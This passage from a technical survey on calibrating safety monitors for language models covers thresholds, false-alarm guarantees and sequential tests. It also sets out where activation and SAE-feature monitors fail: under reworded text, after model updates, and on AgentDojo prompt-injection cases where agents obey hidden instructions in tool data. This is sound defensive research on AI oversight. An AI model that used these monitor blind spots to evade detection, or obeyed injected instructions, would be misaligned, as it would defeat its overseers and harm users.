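Suppose a service handles one million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 80 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 1 alarm in 126 is real. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 1 in 101. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% while the detection rate stayed at 80%. A 1% false-positive rate may still be reasonable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a second,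 more accurate check, but it is hard to justify if the alarm blocks the user.

Some teams weigh the two kinds of error against each other instead. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they could accept an occasional false alarm on a security question. Flagging an extra 1% of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as missing an extra 10% of attacks. In the service above, that means accepting about 1,000 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

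*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* tunes the alarm threshold and steering strength together, because an alarm triggers steering. It selects the highest threshold, and then the weakest steering, that keeps the improvement on validation prompts close to the best available. This procedure finds a good trade-off on validation data but does not guarantee a limit on false alarms in future traffic.

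### Reading a threshold off harmless scores

An engineer can set a threshold from a false-alarm budget using only harmless examples, which helps because nobody knows in advance what attacks will look like. Suppose the engineer scores 1,000 harmless requests with the finished monitor. For a 1% budget, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so that ten requests score above it.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies this method to SAE features in models that read images as well as text. The detector counts how many of its chosen attack-related features are active at each token and averages the counts over the image. For a target false-positive rate of 2%, the threshold is the value that only 2% of clean images exceed. The paper claims that this ensures a rate of at most 2%, but the guarantee holds only for the images used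 to set the threshold.

The false-positive rate on new cases depends on which harmless examples the engineer happened to collect. If many engineers each drew their own 1,000 harmless requests and used the eleventh-highest score as the threshold, 95% of them would have a rate between about 0.55% and 1.84%. About 58% of the engineers would exceed the 1% budget.

### How pooling changes the threshold

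A threshold is valid only for the pooling rule under which it was set. The eight-token request in the first worked example scored 1, 3 or 4 depending on the rule, so the engineer must pool the scores before calibrating the threshold.

The maximum score tends to rise with the length of a text, even a harmless one, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. The mean can become less sensitive, since a short attack raises it less in a longer text. Kramár and colleagues measured both effects by choosing thresholds on short prompts and then testing them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

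| Dense probe and pooling rule | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of 20 maxima, each with its own weights | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

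The probe that sums 20 maxima flagged only 1.1% of short ordinary prompts, so its threshold looked sound until the prompts became longer. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison of pooling rules because both use a linear probe trained on the mean, whereas the other probes also differ in design and training.

Averaging over ten tokens worked well because it prevents an isolated high score from raising an alarm but can still detect a short attack. Another option is a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but each range then needs its own calibration set.

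### How false alarms compound

Length causes trouble because a monitor that checks many times has many chances to be wrong. The same happens over the turns of a conversation or repeated attempts at a task. If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes a whole-task rate of 22.6% after five checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty.

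Monitoring several features multiplies the number of checks. If three features each have a 5% false-positive rate per turn, a ten-turn conversation has 30 chances of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 78.5%.

False alarms are rarely independent, since a feature that causes one on one turn of a conversation will often cause another on the next. If the false-positive rate is p on each of n turns, and nothing is assumed about how the false alarms are related, the share of conversations with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. It is p if the false alarms on every turn fall in the same conversations, and np if no conversation has more than one. An operator therefore can't work out from the per-turn rate alone how many conversations the monitor will flag.

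One correction is to divide the budget by the number of checks. In the example with 30 checks, each gets 5%/30, or about 0.17%. This keeps the total within 5% regardless of how the errors are related. But when the errors mostly coincide, the real rate is far below the budget, and the high thresholds miss attacks that lower ones could catch while staying within it.

Calibrating on whole conversations is usually better. The engineer runs the monitor on each harmless conversation, records only the highest score, and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect how errors within a conversation are related.

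If features have different scales, the engineer can convert each strength to its percentile among harmless readings in a separate dataset, then take the highest percentile across all features and turns. The audit record can still show which feature produced that percentile and at which turn. This method works only if the calibration conversations have about as many turns as the live ones.

### A threshold with a certificate

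In the earlier example, setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score gave a false-alarm rate above the 1% budget more often than not. A stricter rule limits how often that can happen. It uses the false-alarm budget, α, and the accepted chance, δ, that the calibration set will give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above α.

Start with the most cautious choice, an alarm only above the highest of m harmless calibration scores. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed. The threshold is too low only if it is below t, which requires all m calibration scores to be below t. Each one is below t with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − α)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

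m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so the engineer needs 59 independent harmless cases. With fewer, no finite threshold carries the guarantee. Smaller budgets need many more cases:

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.008% | About 37,000 |

The last row is the rate at which half of the alarms would be real in the service with one million conversations.

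With more cases than the minimum, the engineer can use a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest calibration score, it is below t only if fewer than r calibration scores exceed t. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and the engineer picks the largest r for which that probability is at most δ. For 100 cases and a 5% budget, r is 2. For 1,000 cases and a 1% budget, r is 5, so four calibration requests score above the threshold, rather than the ten that would make up 1% of the cases.

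Statisticians call this an order-statistic bound because it uses only the order of the scores. Gao notes that the rule is older than language-model monitoring. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, so it applies to both dense probes and feature monitors.

Feature monitors must handle tied scores carefully because SAE features are inactive most of the time. If a feature is inactive in 97% of harmless conversations, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget may well be zero. An alarm that goes off only above zero flags 3% of harmless conversations, but one that goes off at zero or above flags all of them. Gao's version raises an alarm only when a score is above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid when scores tie.

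The cases must be independent, so 59 turns from six conversations don't count as 59 cases. They must also come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will run on. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect anything, because a threshold too high for any score to reach satisfies any false-alarm budget.

### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for keeping an average loss below a chosen level. When the loss is a false alarm, the engineer takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

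(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the monitor would flag k of n harmless calibration cases, the chance that it flags the next harmless case is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). The 1 added to k counts the next case as a false alarm. The bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1.

With 99 cases and a 5% budget, conformal risk control allows k = 4, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5%. The certified rule with 95% confidence would allow only one of the 99. At the same budget, conformal risk control needs at least 19 cases, while the certified rule needs at least 59.

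However, this rule guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and k = 4, the true rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of calibrations, and lower rates in the others bring the average to 5%. An operator who calibrates once and runs the monitor for months relies on a single calibration set, so the certified rule is a better fit when exceeding the false-positive budget would have serious consequences.

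The method also requires that raising the threshold shift the loss on all cases the same way. False alarms meet this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove them. The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimise does not meet it, because a higher threshold lowers the loss on harmless prompts and raises it on attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The standard method can be slightly too cautious, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes how to use the leftover error budget.

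All of these guarantees apply to traffic as a whole, so a monitor can stay within its overall alarm limit and still flag one group of users far more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a text classifier flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. If few of a service's users were expert chemists, a high flag rate on their questions would barely change the service's average.

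### Tests on outputs as they unfold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check an output repeatedly while a model writes it. An external model scores how safe or correct the output looks so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Alarms are counted per output, so the calibration already accounts for repeated checks. The high-confidence version uses a different statistical bound from the order-statistic rule but gives the same kind of guarantee.

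In one experiment, the monitor had to detect wrong solutions that two models gave to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model solved 26%. In another experiment, the monitor had to detect harmful replies in two collections of conversations. Both methods kept false-alarm rates within their targets. As expected, conformal risk control detected more failures than the high-confidence version.

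Detection depended mainly on the quality of the score. The detection rate was close to 100% on FineHarm, a dataset for which the scoring model had been specially trained, but stayed below 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where a general safety classifier supplied the score. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no external model, the probabilities that the Mistral model gave its own tokens. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the external model's score caught more than 90%.

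None of these monitors used internal activations. The calibration methods should still work for monitors that do, because they don't depend on how the score is computed, but the detection rates are unlikely to be the same.

Schirmer and colleagues also reversed the procedure to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. In this version, the engineer calibrates on harmful cases and picks the least sensitive threshold that still keeps misses within the target. This suits an operator who must catch nearly every case, but false alarms were frequent when the permitted miss rate was low. The reversed procedure also needs harmful examples that resemble future ones, which are much harder to collect than harmless ones.

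### Sequential tests

A threshold on the highest score doesn't account for evidence that builds up over several steps, and ten mildly suspicious steps may be worse than a single alarming one. Sequential tests add up the evidence, using the same betting idea as the e-values that Khera applied to features.

Suppose a step looks suspicious 40% of the time in failing runs and 10% of the time in successful ones. The test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 40/10 = 4 after each suspicious step and by 60/90 = 2/3 after each normal one. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the value ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the run. An alarm level of 20, as in the earlier betting example, therefore limits false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs. Three suspicious steps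 at the start of a run would raise the value to 64 and trigger the alarm.

This solves the compounding problem for runs of unknown length. *Who Drifted* (2026) shows how large the problem can be in a related task, checking whether an automated evaluation system has changed over time. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test raised a false alarm on 3%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same kind of alarm level for agents, so an operator can check after each document retrieval or tool call.

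Engineers must estimate the multipliers from data. If the estimates are wrong, the value may grow in successful runs and the guarantee fails. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) address this in *E-valuator* by combining the two approaches. They estimate the multipliers on one part of the calibration data, then apply the test to successful runs from another part, record the highest value each run reaches, and use those maxima to set a certified threshold.

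The paper's certificate allows a false-alarm rate of α, plus a chance δ that the certificate itself fails. To keep the total within 5%, the paper sets α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which raises the minimum number of successful runs required from 59 to 116.

Sadhuka and colleagues set the false-alarm budget at 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. Raw scores from a language-model judge caught 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successful runs. A certified threshold on the same scores flagged only 12% of successful runs, but caught 36% of failures. Their sequential test caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successful runs. A safety monitor on a public service would need a much tighter budget, so the size of the gain may differ there.

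The evidence on speed conflicts. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their test stopped failing runs earlier than simple thresholds did, while Schirmer and colleagues found that it raised alarms later. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only on the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches extra, difficult cases near the end looks slower. The two studies also used different models. Schirmer and colleagues also found that, on the Mistral solutions, the version of the test that relies on the 1/α level exceeded its false-alarm limit at targets of 5% and 10%.

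Developers can also train a monitor's scores to account for the false-alarm budget. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trained a monitor to stop a coding agent early when a run was going badly. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens and raised the precision of the agent's output from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. That rate may be acceptable for a coding agent, given the tokens saved, but few services could interrupt about one in seven legitimate users.

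### An audit of alarm policies

Gao tested whether dense activation monitors with good AUROCs also work as alarms. He set each threshold on harmless calibration cases using the certified rule, at budgets of 5% and 10% and with 95% confidence. To pass, a monitor had to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets. Gao chose this requirement before the analysis and doesn't present it as a universal standard.

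The audit covers four settings:

- **Models Under Pressure** contains the high-stakes requests that McKenzie and colleagues studied. The alarm unit is one request.
- **LASR** asks whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. The unit is again one request.
- **AgentDojo** is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The monitor reads the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it receives such data, and predicts whether the agent will carry out the hidden instruction. The unit is a case with ten attempts.
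- **ST-WebAgentBench** tests agents that use business software through a browser. The monitor predicts failure before each action, and the unit is a type of task.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, such as the text, with one that uses activations and one that uses both. A model calculates its activations from its input, so an ideal reader of the same input could work out everything they contain, but in practice a text classifier may not.

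| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, detection | 10% budget: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, activation at the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
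| ST-WebAgentBench, activation at the last token | 23 | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The first two monitors stayed within both budgets but missed the 80% requirement. Adding activations to the visible information still raised detection at the 5% budget, by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on LASR (8 to 14). About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appear in its training data. Without those requests, detection at the 5% budget was still 70.7%.

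A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every attack at a given threshold. On AgentDojo, the monitor that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% setting it raised no alarms, either on the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction or on the safe attempts.

For example, suppose that 8% of safe attempts score above every unsafe one and the other 92% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe attempt also flags that 8% of safe attempts. With ten independent safe attempts per case, 57% of cases would contain a false alarm. A certified threshold therefore has to be above every unsafe score, so it catches no unsafe attempts.

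The other AgentDojo monitors failed by raising too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% produced 18.7% with activations alone, 20.0% with visible information alone, and 20.0% with the two combined. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed in some way. The problem was not specific to activations, since the monitor without them also exceeded 10%. Activations added nothing to detection on this benchmark. With these thresholds, the combined monitor caught exactly the same cases as the one that used only visible information.

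ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless units, but a 10% budget needs at least 29 and a 5% budget at least 59. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor abstained. It raised no false alarms, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success, because a monitor with an infinite threshold can't raise any alarms.

The choice of alarm unit changed the AgentDojo results. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the monitor that used only visible information detected 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts were included. Ten attempts represent a system that retries its tasks, so the main results don't predict how a monitor would do on an agent that tries once. False alarms were also uneven, as the same monitor at the 5% budget flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging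 program Slack.

Gao also trained a LASR monitor to optimize ranking only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-positive budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the monitors by AUROC would therefore have meant using the one that performed worse at that budget. This was an exploratory test on results Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

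The audit is too small to show how often activation monitors fail. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and catching none of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. Gao is the only author, and the published check recalculates the results from stored scores without running the agents again. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two settings before designing the analysis.

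All the internal monitors in the audit were dense, so its detection rates are not direct evidence about SAE features. A feature monitor would need as many independent harmless cases as a dense one to certify a threshold. It would need more if engineers also used those cases to choose its features, because the certificate holds only for scores from cases that were not used to build the monitor.

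## What monitors miss when conditions change

A certified threshold holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration cases, but deployed systems encounter new wording and new attacks, and updates change the model. A monitor can fail under these conditions for several reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Cause of failure | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks a word | An alarm for stolen credentials goes off on a story about house keys | Harmful and harmless cases with the same vocabulary |
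| New wording shifts the scores | False alarms quadruple at an unchanged threshold | Error rates at the fixed threshold on new kinds of text |
| The signal shows what the model has read | An agent reads a malicious email and ignores it, but the alarm goes off | Attacked cases only, split by whether the model complied |
| No watched feature covers the behaviour | The list has passwords but not session tokens | Kinds of harm that played no part in choosing the features |
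| The model has changed | A monitor built before fine-tuning stays in place afterwards | The original test set, run again after each update |

### A feature that tracked the word "keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows how a feature that detects a word can look like a convincing detector of task failure. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another. The model had to name the recipient, and it failed on 61 of the sentences. Of 24,576 SAE features, the one that best separated failures from successes was number 17,491, which has an automatic label describing cryptographic keys. Its average strength was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

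Of the 300 sentences, which mentioned eight different objects, 45 mentioned "the keys". The feature was active on those 45 and almost inactive on the rest. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45, compared with 19 of the other 255, so a text search for "keys" would flag 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. For a yes-or-no signal like this search, AUROC is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged, which is 0.838 here. The feature's AUROC was 0.839. On traffic without the word, the feature would have caught almost none of the failures.

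The top 100 features together scored 0.927, about the same as the raw residual stream, so both contain some further signal. That signal could also reflect vocabulary, since the failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from zero to 16.2%.

Removing the feature did not help GPT-2 on the 45 sentences. It got two right instead of three. The researchers conclude that the feature alone didn't cause the failures at that layer, though a group of features or an earlier layer might have. They repeated the study on four new random samples of sentences. GPT-2 still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences each time, but feature 17,491 never ranked first again. An engineer who monitored only the top feature would have picked a different feature from any of the new samples than from the original.

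Dense probes can make the same kind of mistake, as McKenzie and colleagues found with the word "emergency". But a feature's label can make the mistake harder to notice, because "cryptographic keys" sounds like a plausible reason for an alarm. A reviewer would have to read the flagged sentence to see that it was about ordinary keys.

### Perfect scores on an easy test

The ten features in *From Correlation to Cause* had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting the name that GPT-2 small was about to produce. But the negative prompts did not contain the name, so a text search for it would have done equally well. The test left out harder negative prompts, in which the same person gives the object away. The features were much weaker on such prompts, so they might have passed a test that included them.

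The study then changed the prompts in two ways. One version used new places and objects, such as an airport and a coin. The other changed the sentence pattern from "When Mary and John went to..." to "After Mary and John arrived at..., it was John who handed...". AUROC stayed at 1.00 in both cases, but the false-positive rate, averaged over five features, rose from 1% on the original prompts to 3% with the new words and 4% with the new sentence pattern. An operator who keeps the old threshold can therefore get more false alarms even when AUROC is perfect.

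Rewording also weakened the features' influence on the model. Removing a feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.89 logits on the original prompts but by only 0.42 on the reworded ones, even though the features were nearly as active as before. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an ablation result from one kind of text explains an alarm on another.

New names caused a different problem. The ten features had been selected using 16 names, and none of the ten was the most active feature for any of eight new names. Feature 103 was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and two other features were the most active for the remaining four. The SAE had learned these three features, but the selection procedure had not picked them out. The method did not apply to longer names such as Bartholomew, which GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

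#### A second monitor and the cost of errors

The study also paired the features with a hand-written parser, which finds the name that appears twice in a sentence and takes the other name as the recipient. Raising an alarm only when both monitors flagged a prompt removed every false positive and kept the detection rate at 100%, but the author had tuned the parser to the sentence patterns used in the test. Raising an alarm when either monitor flagged a prompt gave the same false-positive rates as the features alone.

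To choose between these combinations, the study imagines a company whose model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. The expected cost per draft is

p(1 − D)M + (1 − p)FR

where p is the share of drafts with an error, D is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate, M is the cost of a missed error and R is the cost of reviewing a correct draft. The study assumes that p is 2%, M is $50 and R is $0.42. Without a monitor, 1,000 drafts cost $1,000. The cheapest option was the features alone at a threshold of 15, with a detection rate of about 99%, almost no false positives and a cost of $8.96. For this calculation, the study assumed that the parser would fail on 5% of real messages. Requiring agreement then lowered detection to 94%, which by the same formula costs about $60 in missed errors.

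The $8.96 is not evidence that the monitor catches errors, because GPT-2 made none in the test batch and D measures how often a feature recognises a name, whether or not the name is wrong. A feature for "Mary" is active even when the draft is correctly addressed to Mary, so a company with one feature per name could flag every draft. Reviewing the 980 correct ones would cost about $412. An error would make the features and the parser disagree, but the study's combined monitor raises an alarm when they agree.

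### Reading an attack and obeying it

An agent that reads a malicious instruction may ignore it, so a monitor needs to distinguish exposure from compliance. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether monitors do this. It uses AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark on which several of Gao's thresholds exceeded their false-alarm budget. The main test has 280 office tasks for Qwen2.5-7B. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the agent saw an attack but did not comply, and in 141 it chose a tool the attacker wanted it to use. Each task has three steps, and the agent calls the tool in the third.

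Sinha first trained a dense probe in the usual way, with the 141 unsafe cases as positives and everything else as negatives. The probe flagged all 141 before the tool call. It also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 cases with no attack, a false alarm rate of 84% on the harmless cases. It ranked every safe case with an attack above every case without one, so its AUROC for detecting exposure to an attack was 1.000. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting whether the agent would comply was only 0.672.

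Every positive training example contains an attack and some of the negatives don't, so detecting the attack improves the probe's training score even though the attack's presence doesn't predict what the agent will do. A test that compares only attacked and clean cases would not reveal this problem, and the same type of probe scored 0.999 on an earlier set of that kind.

Sinha then trained new monitors only on attacked cases, so they had to learn to tell complying from not complying. The figures below are AUROCs for predicting compliance before the tool call.

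| Monitor | Trained on all cases | Trained on attacked cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe, distance from each group's average | 0.672 | 0.763 |
| Dense probe, logistic | Not reported | 0.853 |
| Classifier on word frequencies in the visible text | Not reported | 0.855 |
| Classifier on written descriptions of the activations | 0.556 | 0.570 |

The activations contain information about compliance, but so does the text the agent has read. When Sinha kept all cases with the same user task together in either the training or the test data, the logistic probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. At a detection rate of 90%, the probe flagged 34% of the cases in which the agent ignored the attack, and the text classifier flagged 39%, so both would raise many false alarms. Sinha didn't measure how often these retrained monitors would flag ordinary traffic without attacks.

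The usual training method gave different results on other models. On Mistral-7B, the probe predicted compliance fairly well (0.835) but tended to score clean cases higher than attacks the agent had resisted. On OLMo-2-7B, it detected both exposure and compliance. An engineer therefore can't know whether a monitor detects exposure, compliance or both without testing for each separately.

#### New attacks and other layers

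The most accurate probe, a logistic probe, did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.572 on four other attack templates, while that of the simpler distance-based probe stayed almost level, at 0.756. On travel-booking tasks, the simpler probe's AUROC was 0.837, although the agent complied in only 15 of those cases. Combining the two new sets lowered its AUROC to 0.724, below its value on either set alone, because the probe's scores were on different scales in each. A single threshold would therefore be stricter in one setting than in the other.

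Sinha compared layers 6, 13, 20 and 27 only on synthetic cases. Monitors at all four layers ranked the cases well, but thresholds set on one kind of case drifted on another, even where the ranking stayed perfect. The main Qwen results use layer 20 because the model that writes the descriptions was built for that layer, so these results don't show which layer best predicts compliance.

#### What this means for indexed features

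None of Sinha's monitors used SAE features, so their accuracy figures don't apply to monitors that do. The training problem is still relevant because it comes from the labels. An engineer who ranks features by how well they separate unsafe cases from everything else will tend to select features that detect suspicious instructions. Ranking features on attacked cases alone would avoid this.

It is not known whether any SAE feature tracks compliance. The written descriptions in the table come from a language model trained to put activations into words, and they lost most of the information about compliance. Using three descriptions per activation instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.704, still below the 0.853 from the activations themselves. SAE features are also a readable but incomplete summary of the activation, so they could lose the same information.

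### What the watch list leaves out

A monitor that tracked only the 15 most selective name features in *From Correlation to Cause* would have covered just 31% of the variance in the activation, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. When all 15 features were removed at once, GPT-2 still gave the right name on 98.4% of prompts. The model could evidently produce a name without these features, so their inactivity would not have ruled out a name in the output.

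Monitoring more features helps only if the SAE contains the right ones. Absorption can keep a monitored feature from activating on some examples of its concept, and the SAE's reconstruction error contains information that no feature captures. Engels and colleagues found that the part of this error that a linear function can't predict seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, but still accounts for a proportional share of the drop in the model's performance when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. A larger SAE may therefore recover only some of the missing information.

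A general-purpose SAE can be especially incomplete on specialised text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors, and those errors contained less linear structure that features could have represented. A hospital's monitor might therefore need an SAE trained on clinical text. Even that might not be enough, since Smith and colleagues closed only half of the accuracy gap they had found by training SAEs on chat data.

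Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation predicts more than 90% of the variation in the size of the SAE's reconstruction error. A monitor that computes only fifty features could use such a function to estimate how badly the SAE fits, with one extra dot product per token. A reviewer could take a large estimate as a warning that the features describe the token poorly, but it would not show what they omit.

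Attackers may also adapt to a monitor they know about, so detection rates from tests without such attackers are best treated as upper limits.

### Dense probes after a model update

Companies often update a model without updating its monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how this affects linear dense probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were trained at six layers of the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then ran the same probes on updated versions of the models, for 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, training sample and update.

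Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices instead of the original weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of combinations | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
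| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization had little effect on the probes at any depth. Fine-tuning worsened their performance at most layers, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, where engineers often place monitors. Across all updates, the personal-data probes had a large drop in performance in 57% of combinations, and the unsafe-request probes in 8%. In a small additional test, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in accuracy, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030.

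AUROC can understate how much detection worsens at a strict threshold. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The drop in detection rate is a rough figure because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples. The fine-tuning rates are also less certain than one would expect from 1,680 combinations, because they come from only four fine-tuning runs on each of two models.

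The information usually survived the update. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in the 42 combinations Duan checked. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ onto the old one. The old probe then scores the result:

w·(Ax′) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + b

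The right-hand side shows that the engineer can build the correction into the probe's weights, so it adds no computation at run time. The correction repaired all 111 of the 216 combinations that needed it. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. That is a fairly lenient criterion, but the personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

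The repair makes the new model's activations look like the old model's, so it can't help a probe detect behaviour that the old model never had. This limits its use for safety monitoring. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning introduces many of the behaviours people want to understand.

### Features after a model update

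Indexed features may be more fragile than dense probes under quantization. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept an SAE fixed and compared each feature's strengths on the same text before and after rounding the model's weights. Rounding Gemma-2-2B's weights to seven bits slightly improved its text prediction but degraded 18.7% of its active features. At six bits, only 51.3% survived. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's normal performance that its features still work. The two Duan studies used different quantization methods, so they don't show exactly how much more fragile features are than probes.

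Fine-tuning can change features even when the activations look almost the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. After training on a language-reasoning task, activations at layer 22 of 26 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The lists of feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for feature strengths.

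Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.960 still differ by 28% of their length, which is enough to push many features across their activation thresholds. Some of the affected features had no obvious connection with the training task. For example, four of the ten that Chopra examined at layer 22 concerned computer code, which the task did not involve.

Fine-tuning a model may leave a watched feature unaffected. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and found that the changes at layer 25 mainly affected a small subset of features. An operator would have to check whether the watch list includes any of them.

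Good reconstruction is also not enough to show that the watch list is still valid. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) found that SAEs worked on both the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not on both versions of Gemma 2B. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models and found that SAEs trained on the base versions reconstructed the chat versions' activations only 7% to 9% worse. But on tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, the versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features.

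Galichin and colleagues also ranked Gemma-2-2B's features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 were the same in the base and chat versions, although the same SAE contained all of them. Some of that difference may come from the prompt format, because the chat version used a template that the base version lacks. Even so, an engineer who chose the top 64 on the base model would have missed the other 59 on the chat model. Engineers should therefore repeat the feature selection after fine-tuning, even if the SAE still fits the updated model well.

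## Monitors in use at AI companies

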